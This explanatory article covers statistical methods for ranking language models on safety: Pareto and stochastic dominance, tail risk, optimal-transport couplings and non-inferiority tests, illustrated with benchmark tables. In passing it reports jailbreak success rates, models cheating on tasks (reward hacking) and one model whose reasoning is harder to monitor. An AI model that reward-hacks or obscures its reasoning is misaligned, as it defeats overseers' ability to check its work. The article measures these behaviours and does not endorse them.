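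Each domain has only about 22 usable prompts, so one answer changes a domain score by more than four points. Contreras found no statistically significant difference in average score between any two models after correcting for the number of comparisons. Some of the 46 pairs may therefore be incomparable only by chance.

### A chain of current models

All these models have successors. For current ones, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results on tests that the company writes itself and keeps private, so that developers can't train on them. Its front page in early December 2026 gave three scores for each of three models released in November:

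| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Lower is safer in every column. The first two columns show the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. The reward hacking score is the share of runs in which the model cheated to complete a task, averaged over 25 scenarios.

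GPT-6.2 Astra strictly dominates GPT-6.2 Sol, which strictly dominates Gemini 4 Neon. If the criteria were independent and the models equally good, the chance that all three criteria would rank the three models in the same order would be 1 in 36. But the two misuse tests are so similar that they may nearly always agree. If they always did, the chance would be 1 in 6.

This chain looks like an exception, since leading models are usually incomparable. Neon's reward hacking rate is about seven times Sol's, but Astra's and Sol's scores differ by less than one percentage point in every column. With only three criteria, a model also has few chances to fall behind. On the 15 scores in the Fudan study, even GPT-5.2 dominated only one of the four other models.

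The chain covers only these three tests. Gray Swan lists 16 results for Astra, 9 for Sol and 8 for Neon, so up to five more tests could cover all three models. Results on any of those tests could break the chain but not reverse it, because Neon already does worse than both GPT models on three criteria. A fourth model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 18.6% of runs on the reward hacking test, so it can't dominate any of the three, whatever its other scores.

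### Do new models dominate their predecessors?

A new model does not always dominate its developer's earlier models, even though developers often describe new models as safer. In the two AIR-Bench tables compiled by the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 dominates GLM-4.5-Air, scoring at least 0.29 higher on every criterion. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is incomparable with GPT-5, because it scored higher on three criteria and lower on system and operational risks (0.89, compared with 0.98 for GPT-5).

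DiagSafe includes several pairs of older and newer models, all tested on the same prompts. Kimi-K3 had an overall unsafe rate of 26.8%, up from 18.6% for Kimi-K2.6. A model that is at least as safe as another in every category can't have a higher overall rate on the same prompts, so Kimi-K3 doesn't dominate Kimi-K2.6. Qwen3.8-27B doesn't dominate Qwen3.6-27B either, because its unsafe rate was 8.5%, compared with 7.8% for the older model, although that difference is small.

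DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash improved on its predecessor, from 29.9% to 18.5%. In the main DiagSafe table, every gap of more than 10 points came with dominance on the broad categories, so the new model may well dominate the old one. GLM-5.3 also improved on GLM-5.2, from 20.7% to 13.1%, but some of that gain may come from its reasoning mode. Li and colleagues ran GLM-5.3 with reasoning on, because users can't turn it off, and GLM-5.2 with reasoning off.

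OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, also describe both gains and losses. In the card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI reports that the model did better than GPT-5.1 on tests about suicide and self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, but that one version, GPT-5.2 Instant, generally refuses fewer requests for sexualised text. OpenAI says its testing suggests that this doesn't affect other types of prohibited sexual content or content involving minors.

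People also disagree about which direction is better on this criterion. GPT-5.2 Instant is incomparable with GPT-5.1 for someone who thinks a model should refuse all sexual text, but others won't count the change as a loss.

GPT-6 Astra, released around the start of September 2026, is a clearer case. OpenAI says in its safety overview that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its assigned scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. But Gonzales (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI acknowledges the model is harder to monitor through its written reasoning.

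These results are consistent with GPT-6 Astra dominating GPT-5.6 Sol if the only criteria are how the models behave in tests, but the two are incomparable if the ability to monitor a model's reasoning is also a criterion. There is a good case for including it, since people read that reasoning partly to catch misbehaviour that the tests missed. Halving the number of serious flags may still outweigh the loss of monitorability, but judging that requires deciding how much weight to give each criterion.

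The next upgrade, GPT-6.2 Astra, is at the top of Gray Swan's chain. It matched GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and did worse on some others, so it doesn't dominate GPT-6 Astra on those tests. If it did better on none of them, GPT-6 Astra dominates it.

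## Stochastic dominance: comparing whole distributions of harm

The comparisons so far have used one number per criterion, usually the share of a model's answers that a judge counted as safe or unsafe. An unsafe rate counts a mild insult and a working recipe for a nerve agent as one failure each. Evaluators can instead grade each failure by severity, but if they average the grades, a few mild failures can offset a severe one.

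Suppose judges grade answers as 0 (harmless), 1 (mild), 2 (serious) or 3 (severe), and two models answer the same prompts:

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 0.10 |
| B | 91% | 8% | 1% | 0% | 0.10 |

The averages are equal, and A has the lower unsafe rate, 6% to B's 9%. But 1% of A's answers are severe, and none of B's are. If a service sent A a million requests like these, it would get about 10,000 severe answers. A reader who saw only the averages and the unsafe rates would probably still choose A.

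Stochastic dominance applies dominance to whole probability distributions of outcomes instead of single scores. It is a standard tool in economics and finance for choosing between risky investments. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) used it to compare language models by how bad their worst answers are.

Some tests record only one answer per prompt, which is too few to show the distribution of a model's answers. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. If 1% of a model's answers to a prompt are harmful, a single answer will be harmless 99% of the time, while a hundred answers will include at least one harmful answer about 63% of the time. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns especially about tests that switch the randomness off and always take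 the most likely next word. A model can pass such a test on every run and still produce harmful answers in normal use. The paper also argues that this gap between test results and normal use grows as models become more capable.

### First-order dominance

One model dominates another to first order if, for every severity level, it gives answers at or above that level no more often than the other model, and less often for at least one level. The relevant figures for A and B are:

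| Model | Level 1 or above | Level 2 or above | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| B | 9% | 1% | 0% |

A does better in the first column and B does better in the other two, so neither dominates the other to first order. First-order dominance here is Pareto dominance with the three columns as the criteria.

First-order dominance also has an equivalent in terms of people's preferences. Let h₀, h₁, h₂ and h₃ be the amounts of harm that somebody assigns to the four levels. The average harm from a model's answers is then

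h₀ + (h₁ − h₀) × P(level 1 or above) + (h₂ − h₁) × P(level 2 or above) + (h₃ − h₂) × P(level 3).

This is a weighted sum of the three columns, plus a constant. The weights are the changes in harm from one level to the next, so they can't be negative if a higher level is never less harmful. By the theorem about weighted sums, one model is at least as good as another in every column exactly when everyone who prefers less harm assigns it an average harm no higher than the other's.

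People who prefer less harm can disagree about A and B. Someone who thinks all failures are equally bad prefers A, while someone who worries only about severely harmful answers prefers B.

Another way to check the same condition is to sort each model's answers from worst to best and compare them rank by rank. A model is at least as good to first order if its answer at every rank is no worse than the other model's answer at that rank. This assumes equal numbers of answers. With unequal numbers, statisticians compare percentiles. Per hundred answers, B does better than A at ranks 1 to 3, they tie at ranks 4 to 6, and A does better at ranks 7 to 9.

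### Second-order dominance

Most people would worry more about the step from a serious answer to a severe one than about the step from a harmless answer to a mild one. Second-order dominance requires agreement only among people who consider each step up the harm scale at least as bad as the step before. Because fewer people have to agree, it can rank pairs of models that first-order dominance leaves unranked.

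For harm, one model dominates another to second order if the average severity of its worst p% of answers is no higher than the other model's for every p, and lower for at least one p. In finance, the average over the worst p% of outcomes is called "tail value at risk" or "conditional value at risk" (CVaR).

| Model | Worst 1% | Worst 3% | Worst 6% | Worst 9% | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
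| A | 3.00 | 2.33 | 1.67 | 1.11 | 0.10 |
| B | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.11 | 0.10 |

B's average is lower for every share below 9% and equal to A's from there on. B therefore dominates A to second order.

To see why this matches the preferences, write s₁, s₂ and s₃ for the three steps in harm. The average harm is also equal to

h₀ + s₁ × E₁ + (s₂ − s₁) × E₂ + (s₃ − s₂) × E₃,

where E₁ is the average severity, E₂ is the average amount by which answers exceed level 1, and E₃ is the average amount by which they exceed level 2. If the steps never shrink, none of these weights is negative. A's three figures are 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, and B's are 0.10, 0.01 and 0. B is at least as good on all three, so everyone whose steps never shrink agrees that B does no more harm on average.

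This result depends on scoring the levels 0, 1, 2 and 3, which spaces them equally. B keeps its second-order dominance if the steps between the higher levels are larger, but can lose it if they are smaller. Suppose judges consider any failure serious and score the levels 0, 2, 3 and 4. A then averages 0.16 and B averages 0.19, but A's worst answers are still worse than B's, so neither model dominates. In general, B dominates A only if the harm values of levels 2 and 3 (with level 0 at zero) add up to at least five times that of level 1. First-order dominance depends only on the order of the levels, so changing the numbers doesn't affect it as long as the order stays the same.

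Textbooks usually state second-order dominance for gains such as investment returns, where low outcomes are bad. Nitsure and colleagues also score every metric so that higher is better. Anyone using harm scores has to flip their sign first or compare upper tails, as above. Comparing lower tails of harm by mistake can reverse the verdict. The result then reflects the views of people who think each step up in harm is less bad than the one before, and all of them prefer A.

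Any model that dominates another to first order also dominates it to second order. A model that dominates to second order can't have a higher average severity, because the average over all answers is one of the figures compared. So a model with a slightly higher average can't dominate to either order, even if it gives fewer severe answers. If B gave mild answers 9% of the time instead of 8%, its average would be 0.11 and it would no longer dominate A, although it would still never give a severe answer.

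Some common risk penalties conflict with both orders, including the standard deviation, as Nitsure and colleagues point out. If an evaluator adds the standard deviation to the average severity, a model whose answers are all at level 1 scores 1.00. A model with 85% of its answers at level 1 and 15% at level 0 scores 0.85 + 0.36 = 1.21, which looks worse even though none of its answers is more harmful. The average over the worst p% never conflicts with second-order dominance in this way.

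### Tolerating a small violation

With thousands of answers, two sorted lists often cross, and a single crossing rules out first-order dominance. Leshno and Levy introduced almost stochastic dominance in 2002 to allow for small violations.

In Nitsure and colleagues' version, an evaluator compares the sorted lists rank by rank and squares the gaps. The violation ratio is the sum of squared gaps at ranks where the first model is worse, divided by the sum at all ranks. The ratio is 0 if the first model is never worse and 1 if it is never better. The first model almost dominates the second if the ratio is at most a threshold ε that the evaluator chooses.

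A and B are each worse than the other at three of the hundred ranks, by one level each time. Both ratios are therefore 3/6, or 0.5, so neither model almost dominates the other for any ε below 0.5.

Another pair shows how the tolerance can go wrong:

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| D | 95% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

D is worse than C only at rank 1, where D has a level 3 answer and C has a level 2 answer. The squared gap there is 1, and the squared gaps over all hundred ranks add up to 44, so D's violation ratio is 1/44, or 0.023. D almost dominates C even with a threshold of 0.05.

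C fails six times as often as D, so many people would agree that D is safer. But the violation that the rule allows consists of all of D's severe answers, and if level 3 means usable help with a biological weapon, those answers may matter more than everything else in the table. The second-order version is even more lenient here. It compares running totals of severity, starting from the worst answer, and squares the gaps between them. D's total is higher only near the start of the list, and C's is far higher for the rest, so D's ratio is about 0.00002.

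Almost dominance therefore suits small violations that come from noise or mild answers. If evaluators are concerned about rare catastrophic help, they should check where on the severity scale a violation occurs before ignoring it.

### Comparing language models by their worst answers

Nitsure and colleagues tested almost dominance with thresholds of 0.08, 0.25 and 0.4. They also defined "relative" dominance, which requires no threshold and ranks many models by each one's average violation ratio against all the others, lowest first.

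Relative dominance produces a complete ranking, so it no longer identifies incomparable pairs. Adding a third model to the comparison can also reverse the order of two others, if the one that narrowly wins head to head does worse against the third. Plain stochastic dominance between two models doesn't depend on which other models are compared.

Their first experiment used Mix-Instruct, a dataset with 5,000 test instructions, answers from 12 language models and eight automatic quality metrics. They used scores from ChatGPT as a stand-in for human judgement. The second-order ranking agreed fairly well with the ranking from ChatGPT's scores, with a Kendall's τ between 0.7 and 0.75, but the ranking by mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure of how often a model beats others, did not. Flan-T5 came sixth by mean win rate but close to last by the other methods. A win rate doesn't measure how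 badly a model loses, so a model with some very poor answers can still rank well.

In the second experiment, on toxic text, Nitsure and colleagues gave five models roughly 10,000 toxic and 10,000 non-toxic prompts and collected ten continuations of each. Perspective API, an automatic scorer, rated the text on six measures, including insults, threats and profanity. MosaicML's MPT 30b ranked first, ahead of three Llama 2 models and Falcon 40b. Among the Llama 2 models, the larger ones ranked as more toxic. First-order and second-order rankings mostly agreed, so giving extra weight to bad tails changed little here.

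The details of scoring mattered more. Falcon 40b came fourth when the scorer was given only the continuation, and second when it was also given the prompt. MPT stood out on toxic prompts alone, and the smallest Llama stood out on non-toxic prompts alone. All five models are now old, but the same choices affect any new ranking, because a distribution of harm always depends on which prompts are used and how the responses are scored.

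#### How the weights come back

First-order and second-order dominance compare one number per answer, and these experiments had six or eight. Nitsure and colleagues combined them into what they call a metrics portfolio. For each metric, they replace an answer's score with its percentile among the answers of all the models. They then take a weighted geometric mean:

R = F₁^λ₁ × F₂^λ₂ × … × F_N^λ_N,

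where the F's are the answer's percentiles, written as fractions, and the λ's are weights that add up to 1. The weights represent how important each metric is to the user.

The choice of weights can decide which of two answers looks better. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for avoiding threats and 0.3 for avoiding insults, and another scores 0.6 and 0.7. With equal weights, the second answer scores higher, 0.65 to 0.60. With weights of 0.8 on threats and 0.2 on insults, the first scores higher, 0.78 to 0.62. Dominance was meant to avoid an exchange rate between kinds of harm, but the weights build one into every answer's score, and a reader of the final ranking can't see it. "Model A dominates model B" then means that A's portfolio dominates B's at those weights.

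Percentiles keep only the order of the answers, so the worst answer in the pool gets the same percentile whether it is slightly worse than the next one or far worse. A second-order test on the portfolio therefore gives extra weight to low percentiles, which isn't quite the same as giving extra weight to severe harm.

Nitsure and colleagues also combined the metrics without weights, scoring each answer by the share of all answers it beats on every metric. The ranking was closer to ChatGPT's, probably because this method accounts for how the metrics vary together. But it needs much more data as metrics are added, since few answers beat each other on all eight. It also took about an hour and a half to compute on 5,000 samples, compared with less than a second for the weighted version.

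### Training a model to have a thinner tail

Developers can also use stochastic dominance during training. Safe RLHF trains a model to give helpful answers while keeping their average harmfulness score, called "cost", below a limit. A limit on the average allows a few very harmful answers as long as the rest score low enough. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the limit with a condition based on first-order dominance over the model's earlier version.

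Their training objective adds up the gaps at the percentiles where the new model has a lower harm score than the old one, and requires the total to reach a target. This doesn't enforce dominance, because percentiles where the new model is worse don't count against it. In principle, a model could meet the target by improving its ordinary answers while its worst answers got worse. Chittepu and colleagues show that meeting the target guarantees some reduction in risk if the target is larger than the total of the gaps at the percentiles where the new model is worse, and a reduction by the full target if there are no such percentiles. They report that the gaps at these percentiles typically shrink towards zero during training. They also tried weighting the percentiles, for example by counting only the upper tail.

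They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with seven versions of the method and judged the answers with the same cost scorer they had used in training. By this measure, 93% of the Safe RLHF model's answers were safe, compared with 88% to 97% for the dominance versions. The version that weighted all percentiles equally got 92%, so moving from an average to first-order dominance did not by itself give more safe answers. The version that counted only the upper tail did best, with 97%.

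That version also had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in the upper tail, so neither model can dominate the other to second order. Choosing between them means deciding how much extra average harm to accept for less harm in the upper tail. The upper-tail version gave less helpful answers, according to the reward scorer.

On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful prompts, a different language model judged which of two answers was less harmful. The upper-tail version beat Safe RLHF on 29% of prompts, lost on 25%, and tied on the rest. The win and loss rates each varied by about seven percentage points between training runs, so the four-point lead is weak evidence of an improvement. The equal-weight version lost slightly more often than it won.

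### Several criteria at once

Comparing models on each kind of harm separately can miss how often different harms occur in the same answer. Suppose half of model E's answers are harmless and the other half contain both an insult and a privacy violation. Every answer from model F contains exactly one of the two harms, with equal frequency. The models tie on each criterion, because half of each model's answers contain an insult and half contain a privacy violation. Yet somebody who wants as many harmless answers as possible will prefer E, and somebody who thinks two harms in one answer are far worse than one will prefer F.

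Multivariate stochastic dominance compares the joint distributions. Model A dominates model B if we can pair each of A's answers with one of B's, using every answer exactly once, so that A's answer is at least as safe as its partner on every criterion. Such a pairing, extended to probability distributions, is called a coupling. For a strict improvement, the two distributions must also differ. E and F have no suitable coupling in either direction, because E's doubly harmful answers are worse than any of F's, and F has no harmless answers to match E's.

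A coupling that pairs each of A's outcomes with one of B's, with A no more harmful on any criterion, exists exactly when A's average harm is no higher than B's under every way of combining the criteria that counts more harm on any of them as worse. With a single criterion, the best pairing matches worst with worst, second-worst with second-worst, and so on, which gives first-order dominance again.

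The paired answers can come from different prompts, which is reasonable if the scores mean the same thing on every prompt. If a score of 2 means a rude remark on one prompt and a dangerous instruction on another, the pairing treats very different failures as equal.

#### Searching for a pairing

*Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) treats the search for a pairing as an optimal-transport problem. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving material from one set of places to another with the least total effort. Here, each pair of answers has a penalty that depends on how much worse A's answer is than B's on each criterion, added up over the criteria. The penalty is zero if A's answer is at least as safe on all of them. A dominates B if the smallest total penalty over all pairings is zero.

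When the smallest total penalty over all pairings is above zero, dividing it by the smallest total penalty for differences in both directions gives a violation ratio between 0 and 1. This ratio extends almost dominance to several criteria. The sum over criteria still depends on their scales, so doubling the scale of one criterion increases the penalty for its shortfalls. Rescaling can change the size of a violation, but it doesn't affect exact dominance because a penalty of zero stays zero.

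The cost becomes harder to estimate from a sample as criteria are added. With d criteria and n answers, the error generally shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), so with nine criteria, halving the error would take about 2⁹, or 512, times as many answers. Rioux and colleagues add a penalty that favours matching each answer partially with many others. The error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many answers. The penalty also lets computers solve the problem much faster.

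However, the penalised ratio no longer measures exact dominance. It reaches zero only if every answer from A is at least as safe as every answer from B, which is a much stricter condition than dominance. Rioux and colleagues prove that the penalised costs approach the exact ones as the penalty shrinks. They also show how to calculate confidence limits by bootstrapping, or repeatedly resampling the existing data. In practice, an evaluator uses the method to test for almost dominance at a chosen threshold.

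Rioux and colleagues tested the method on the 12 models from Mix-Instruct, using nine metrics and between 100 and 5,000 samples. Its ranking agreed with ChatGPT's more closely than rankings from either kind of portfolio did, and its results were stable with fairly few samples. However, the metrics measure the quality of answers rather than their safety. Rioux and colleagues also used a points system to combine the pairwise results into a single ranking, so the published comparison doesn't show which pairs were incomparable.

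### Combining grades with numbers

A safety evaluation may have numbers for some criteria and only grades for others. To put them all on one scale, evaluators must either decide how many points each grade is worth or reduce the numbers to grades, which loses information that could help rank the models.

Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, handle both kinds of criteria with a preference system. It consists of a set of possible outcomes and two relations:

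- The first relation says which outcomes are at least as good as which others. For score vectors, this is "at least as good on every criterion".
- The second relation compares improvements. It says that going from one outcome to a better one is at least as large a gain as going from some other outcome to a better one.

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. It is compatible with the preference system if it respects both relations. Model A dominates model B in the generalized sense if A's average utility is at least as high as B's for every compatible utility function. Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues applied this definition to classifiers, programs that sort data into categories, but it works for any scored outcomes.

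The second relation can contain very little information about the size of improvements, or a lot. *Robust Statistical Comparison of Random Variables* (2023) explains that generalized dominance becomes ordinary stochastic dominance if there is no such information, and a comparison of averages if the information is complete.

*Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2024) gives a rule for filling in the second relation when some criteria are numbers and others are grades. One improvement is at least as large as another if it gains at least as much on every numerical criterion and, on every graded criterion, starts at the same grade or lower and ends at the same grade or higher. Going from 70% and "poor" to 90% and "good" is at least as large an improvement as going from 75% and "fair" to 85% and "good". But the rule doesn't compare going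 from "poor" to "fair" with going from "fair" to "good".

Under this rule, if every criterion is numerical and every combination of scores is possible, the only compatible utility functions are weighted sums of the scores. Generalized dominance then reduces to plain dominance between the models' average scores, so the tails matter only through their effect on those averages. In the first example of this section, treating severity levels 0 to 3 as numbers would make A and B tie at 0.10. An evaluator who cares about severe answers should treat severity as a grade, or state in the second relation that each step up the scale is at least as bad as the one before. Adding that statement makes generalized dominance on the severity scale the same as second-order dominance.

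#### The linear program

There are usually infinitely many compatible utility functions, but linear programming can check them all at once if the set of outcomes is finite. Each utility function is then a list of numbers, one for each outcome, and the conditions on these numbers are linear inequalities. A computer can therefore find the compatible function that is least favourable to model A relative to model B. If A's average utility is at least as high as B's under that function, A dominates B.

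For the severity example, let u₀ to u₃ be the utilities of the four levels, with u₀ = 1 and u₃ = 0. A's average utility minus B's is

0.03u₀ − 0.05u₁ + 0.01u₂ + 0.01u₃.

If severity grades only rank answers, the conditions are 1 ≥ u₁ ≥ u₂ ≥ 0. The lowest value is −0.02, at u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0, which describes somebody who doesn't mind mild answers and thinks serious and severe ones are equally bad. Because this value is negative, A doesn't dominate B.

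Reversing all the signs gives B's lead over A. The minimum of this lead is −0.03, at u₁ = u₂ = 0, where every failure is equally bad, so B doesn't dominate A either. If the evaluator also requires that the steps never shrink, the minimum rises to 0 and B dominates A. When dominance fails, the program's output includes a set of values under which the other model is better, which helps explain the verdict.

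Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues also allow a threshold δ, the minimum difference in utility that every strict preference in the system must make, on a scale from 0 to 1. This excludes utility functions that give a criterion almost no importance, so raising δ can add verdicts but never remove any. In the severity example without the condition on steps, neither model dominates for any δ below 1/3. At 1/3, all three steps must be equal, and the models tie.

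#### Testing the result

The linear program describes only the sample, so a different sample might give a different answer. Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues use a permutation test to check for this. They pool the results of both classifiers, split the pool at random into two groups of equal size, and run the linear program as if each group belonged to one classifier. They repeat this many times. If the value from the real data is higher than 95% of the values from the random splits, the result is significant at the 5% level.

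The test's starting assumption is that the second classifier dominates the first, with identical performance as the extreme case. A significant result is evidence against that assumption, but doesn't prove that the first classifier dominates the second. Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues say they would have preferred to start from the assumption that the first does not dominate the second, but that this version is difficult to analyse.

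They tested the method on simulated results for seven classifiers with two criteria, where ten pairs had a true dominance relation, and compared it with a simple alternative that requires a significant lead on each criterion separately. In all 12 set-ups, which differed in the size of the true gaps and the number of data sets, the method recovered the true order at least as well as the alternative. Setting δ to 0.00001 improved recovery further, although such a small threshold barely changes which pairs count as dominance.

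#### The GSD-front

The GSD-front is the set of models that no other model strictly dominates under generalized stochastic dominance (GSD). Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues proposed it as a smaller alternative to the ordinary frontier. When each criterion on each data set counts separately, a model is excluded from the ordinary frontier only if some rival is at least as good on every criterion and every data set. In their slides for the paper, they observe that this frontier will commonly contain every classifier.

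They illustrate the difference with two imaginary classifiers, tested on four data sets for accuracy and speed:

| Classifier | Data set 1 | Data set 2 | Data set 3 | Data set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₂ | 0.75, slow | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast | 0.96, slow |
| C₃ | 0.99, slow | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast | 0.75, slow |

C₃ is more accurate on the first two data sets and C₂ on the last two, so both are on the ordinary frontier. But if all four data sets are equally likely, the order of the columns doesn't matter. Pairing C₃'s results with C₂'s in reverse order gives three ties and one pair in which C₃ is more accurate, 0.99 to 0.96, at the same speed. C₃ therefore dominates C₂, and only C₃ is on the GSD-front. Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues prove that every model on the GSD-front is also on the ordinary frontier.

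Averaging over data sets in this way is sometimes wrong for safety tests. If data set 1 is about spam and data set 4 is about explosives, a developer can't treat their scores as interchangeable. The method is suitable when the data sets are a random sample of similar tasks, so different kinds of harm should be separate criteria.

Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues compared seven classifiers on 80 real data sets from the platform OpenML. They treated accuracy as a number, but training time and running time as grades, because both times depend heavily on the computer. CART, a simple decision-tree method, dominated four of the other six classifiers. No other pair was comparable, so three classifiers remained on the front.

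They then tested whether another method, the support vector machine, was on the front of a smaller group. The test confirmed this at the 5% level for a group with four rivals that did not include CART. The result would still hold if up to 7 of the 80 data sets had come from an unknown, unrepresentative source. This check is valuable because nobody draws benchmark data sets at random from all possible tasks.

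Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025) applied the GSD-front to language models in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*. They compared human-written continuations of 50 encyclopedia and news article openings with continuations that a Qwen model generated using five methods of choosing the next word. One criterion was an automatic quality score. The other two were ratings from 1 to 5 by two of the researchers, who didn't know where each text came from. The method treated these ratings only as ordered grades, ignoring the size of the gaps between them.

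The human texts were on the GSD-front at the 5% level, which is significant evidence that none of the five methods dominated them. That doesn't show that the human texts dominated any of the methods. The result was fragile, because it would hold if one of the 50 prompts were unrepresentative but not if two were. Safety evaluators could use the same test to show that no rival dominates a new model.

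## Establishing dominance from limited test data

Suppose two models are equally safe on all ten criteria, and an evaluator tests each criterion with its own set of prompts. Because of sampling error, each model has an even chance of getting the higher score on each criterion. If no scores tie, the two models look incomparable 99.8% of the time, and the results suggest a trade-off between kinds of safety that doesn't exist. More prompts would make the false leads smaller, but each model would still have some.

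Sampling error can also hide real dominance. Suppose model A is safer than model B by one standard error (the typical sampling error in the measured difference) on each of ten criteria. A will score higher on any given criterion 84% of the time, but higher on all ten only 18% of the time. Permutation tests can handle sampling error in whole distributions, but simpler methods are enough when each criterion is measured by a single failure rate.

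### The evidence for each verdict

A published score is an estimate of a model's true score, which is what the model would get over all the prompts of the kind that the test samples. Dominance and incomparability are claims about true scores, and they need different evidence:

| Verdict | What the data must show |
|---|---|
| A dominates B | A is no worse than B on every criterion and better on at least one |
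| Incomparable | A is better on at least one criterion and B is better on at least one other |
| Practically tied | Neither model is better on any criterion by enough to matter |
| Unresolved | None of the above |

A published table should mark incomparable and unresolved pairs differently, because further testing should confirm that an incomparable pair is correctly labeled, while an unresolved pair may turn out to belong to any of the other three categories.

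### Showing that a model is no worse

If models A and B are truly equal on a criterion, an evaluator testing at the 5% level will find A better only 5% of the time, however many prompts they use. To show that A is no worse, evaluators can set a non-inferiority margin before testing, as in drug trials. The margin is the largest loss on a criterion that still counts as "no worse".

*Through the looking glass*, an explanation of non-inferiority trials, describes the usual procedure. The evaluator calculates a confidence interval for A's score minus B's. If the lower end is above the negative of the margin, A is non-inferior. If it is also above zero, A is better.

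In the November 2025 AIR-Bench table, for example, GLM scores 0.29 on system and operational risks, just below Grok-4's 0.30. If this domain has a quarter of the test's 5,694 prompts and each answer either passes or fails, the standard error of the difference is 0.017. The 95% lower limit is then −0.01 − 1.645 × 0.017, or about −0.04, so GLM is non-inferior at a margin of 0.05 but not at 0.02.

GLM's leads on the other three domains are 0.11, 0.29 and 0.19, too large to be sampling error. An evaluator who had fixed a margin of 0.05 could report that GLM dominates Grok-4 within that margin. Without a margin, the pair is unresolved, because Grok-4's lead of 0.01 may be noise and so doesn't establish that the models are incomparable.

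#### The intersection-union test

To show that A is no worse on ten criteria, the evaluator can test each criterion separately at the 5% level and accept the overall claim only if all ten tests succeed. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. It needs no correction for the number of criteria.

To see why, suppose the overall claim is false. Then A is worse than B by more than the margin on at least one criterion, say privacy. The evaluator accepts the claim only if A passes the privacy test, which A wrongly passes at most 5% of the time. Requiring A to pass the other nine tests as well can't make wrongly accepting the claim more likely.

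*The impact of allocation bias on test decisions in clinical trials* cites Berger for the same rule in trials with several endpoints, the outcomes a trial measures. Requiring success on every endpoint doesn't raise the risk of a false positive, according to the US drug regulator's guidance, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2022). Some people have suggested testing each endpoint at a significance level of 6% or 7% to make up for the difficulty of passing them all. The FDA rejects this because it would weaken the evidence on endpoints that are each essential.

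The intersection-union test is often much stricter than its 5% level suggests. If A is exactly at the margin on all ten criteria and the tests are independent, A passes with probability 0.05^10, or about 1 in 10 trillion. The error rate approaches 5% only when A is at the margin on one criterion and far above it on the rest. *A Direct Approach to Simultaneous Tests of Superiority and Noninferiority* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) cites simulations in which most existing tests for "no worse on all, better on at least one" were very conservative, and proposes a more direct test of the combined claim.

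The rule covers a single claim that model A dominates model B. Eight models give 56 such claims, and testing each at 5% could produce several false positives. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 56.

#### Choosing the margin

The margin can differ between criteria. A loss of one percentage point may be acceptable on defamation but not on nerve agents. The evaluator should fix the margins before seeing any results, because afterwards they could always choose a margin just wide enough to make an observed loss acceptable.

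The margin should apply to leads as well as losses. Otherwise, with enough prompts, an evaluator could show that B leads A by 0.2 points on privacy and also that A is "no worse" within a margin of one point. The pair could then count both as incomparable and as a case of dominance. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, describe an "indifference margin" that would prevent this, since a lead counts only if the evaluator can show from the data that it exceeds the margin. Their example is 2 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They recommend choosing the margin from subject knowledge, or choosing it on one part of the data and testing on the rest. For safety, subject knowledge seems the better guide, because the spread of the scores doesn't show how much harm is tolerable.

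Small permitted losses can add up. If a developer shows that each new model is at most one point worse than the last, the fifth new model could be five points worse than the original. Comparing each new model with a fixed older one, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal this.

### Showing that a model is better on at least one criterion

Requiring A to be better on at least one criterion gives it several chances to pass by luck, whereas requiring it to be no worse on every criterion does not. The FDA calculates that if a drug has no effect and each endpoint has a 2.5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 5% with two independent endpoints and 22% with ten. If A were equal to the other model on ten independent criteria, testing each at the 5% level used here would find A better on at least one about 40% of the time.

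The Bonferroni correction, the standard remedy for running several tests, divides the significance level by the number of criteria, so an overall level of 5% across ten criteria becomes 0.5% for each test. An evaluator can avoid this stricter threshold by naming one criterion in advance and testing for a lead on that criterion alone.

Another way is to test whether A's average over the ten criteria is higher than B's. If A's true average is higher, A must be better on at least one criterion, so a single test at the 5% level is enough. This works well when A has small leads on many criteria. The test shows only that A leads on some criterion, so the weights in the average don't settle any trade-off between criteria.

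For a single criterion, an evaluator who has shown that A is no worse than B can use the same confidence interval, without correction, to test whether A is better. *Recommendations for designing and analysing multi-arm non-inferiority trials* reports an FDA warning that doing this with several endpoints can raise the error rate.

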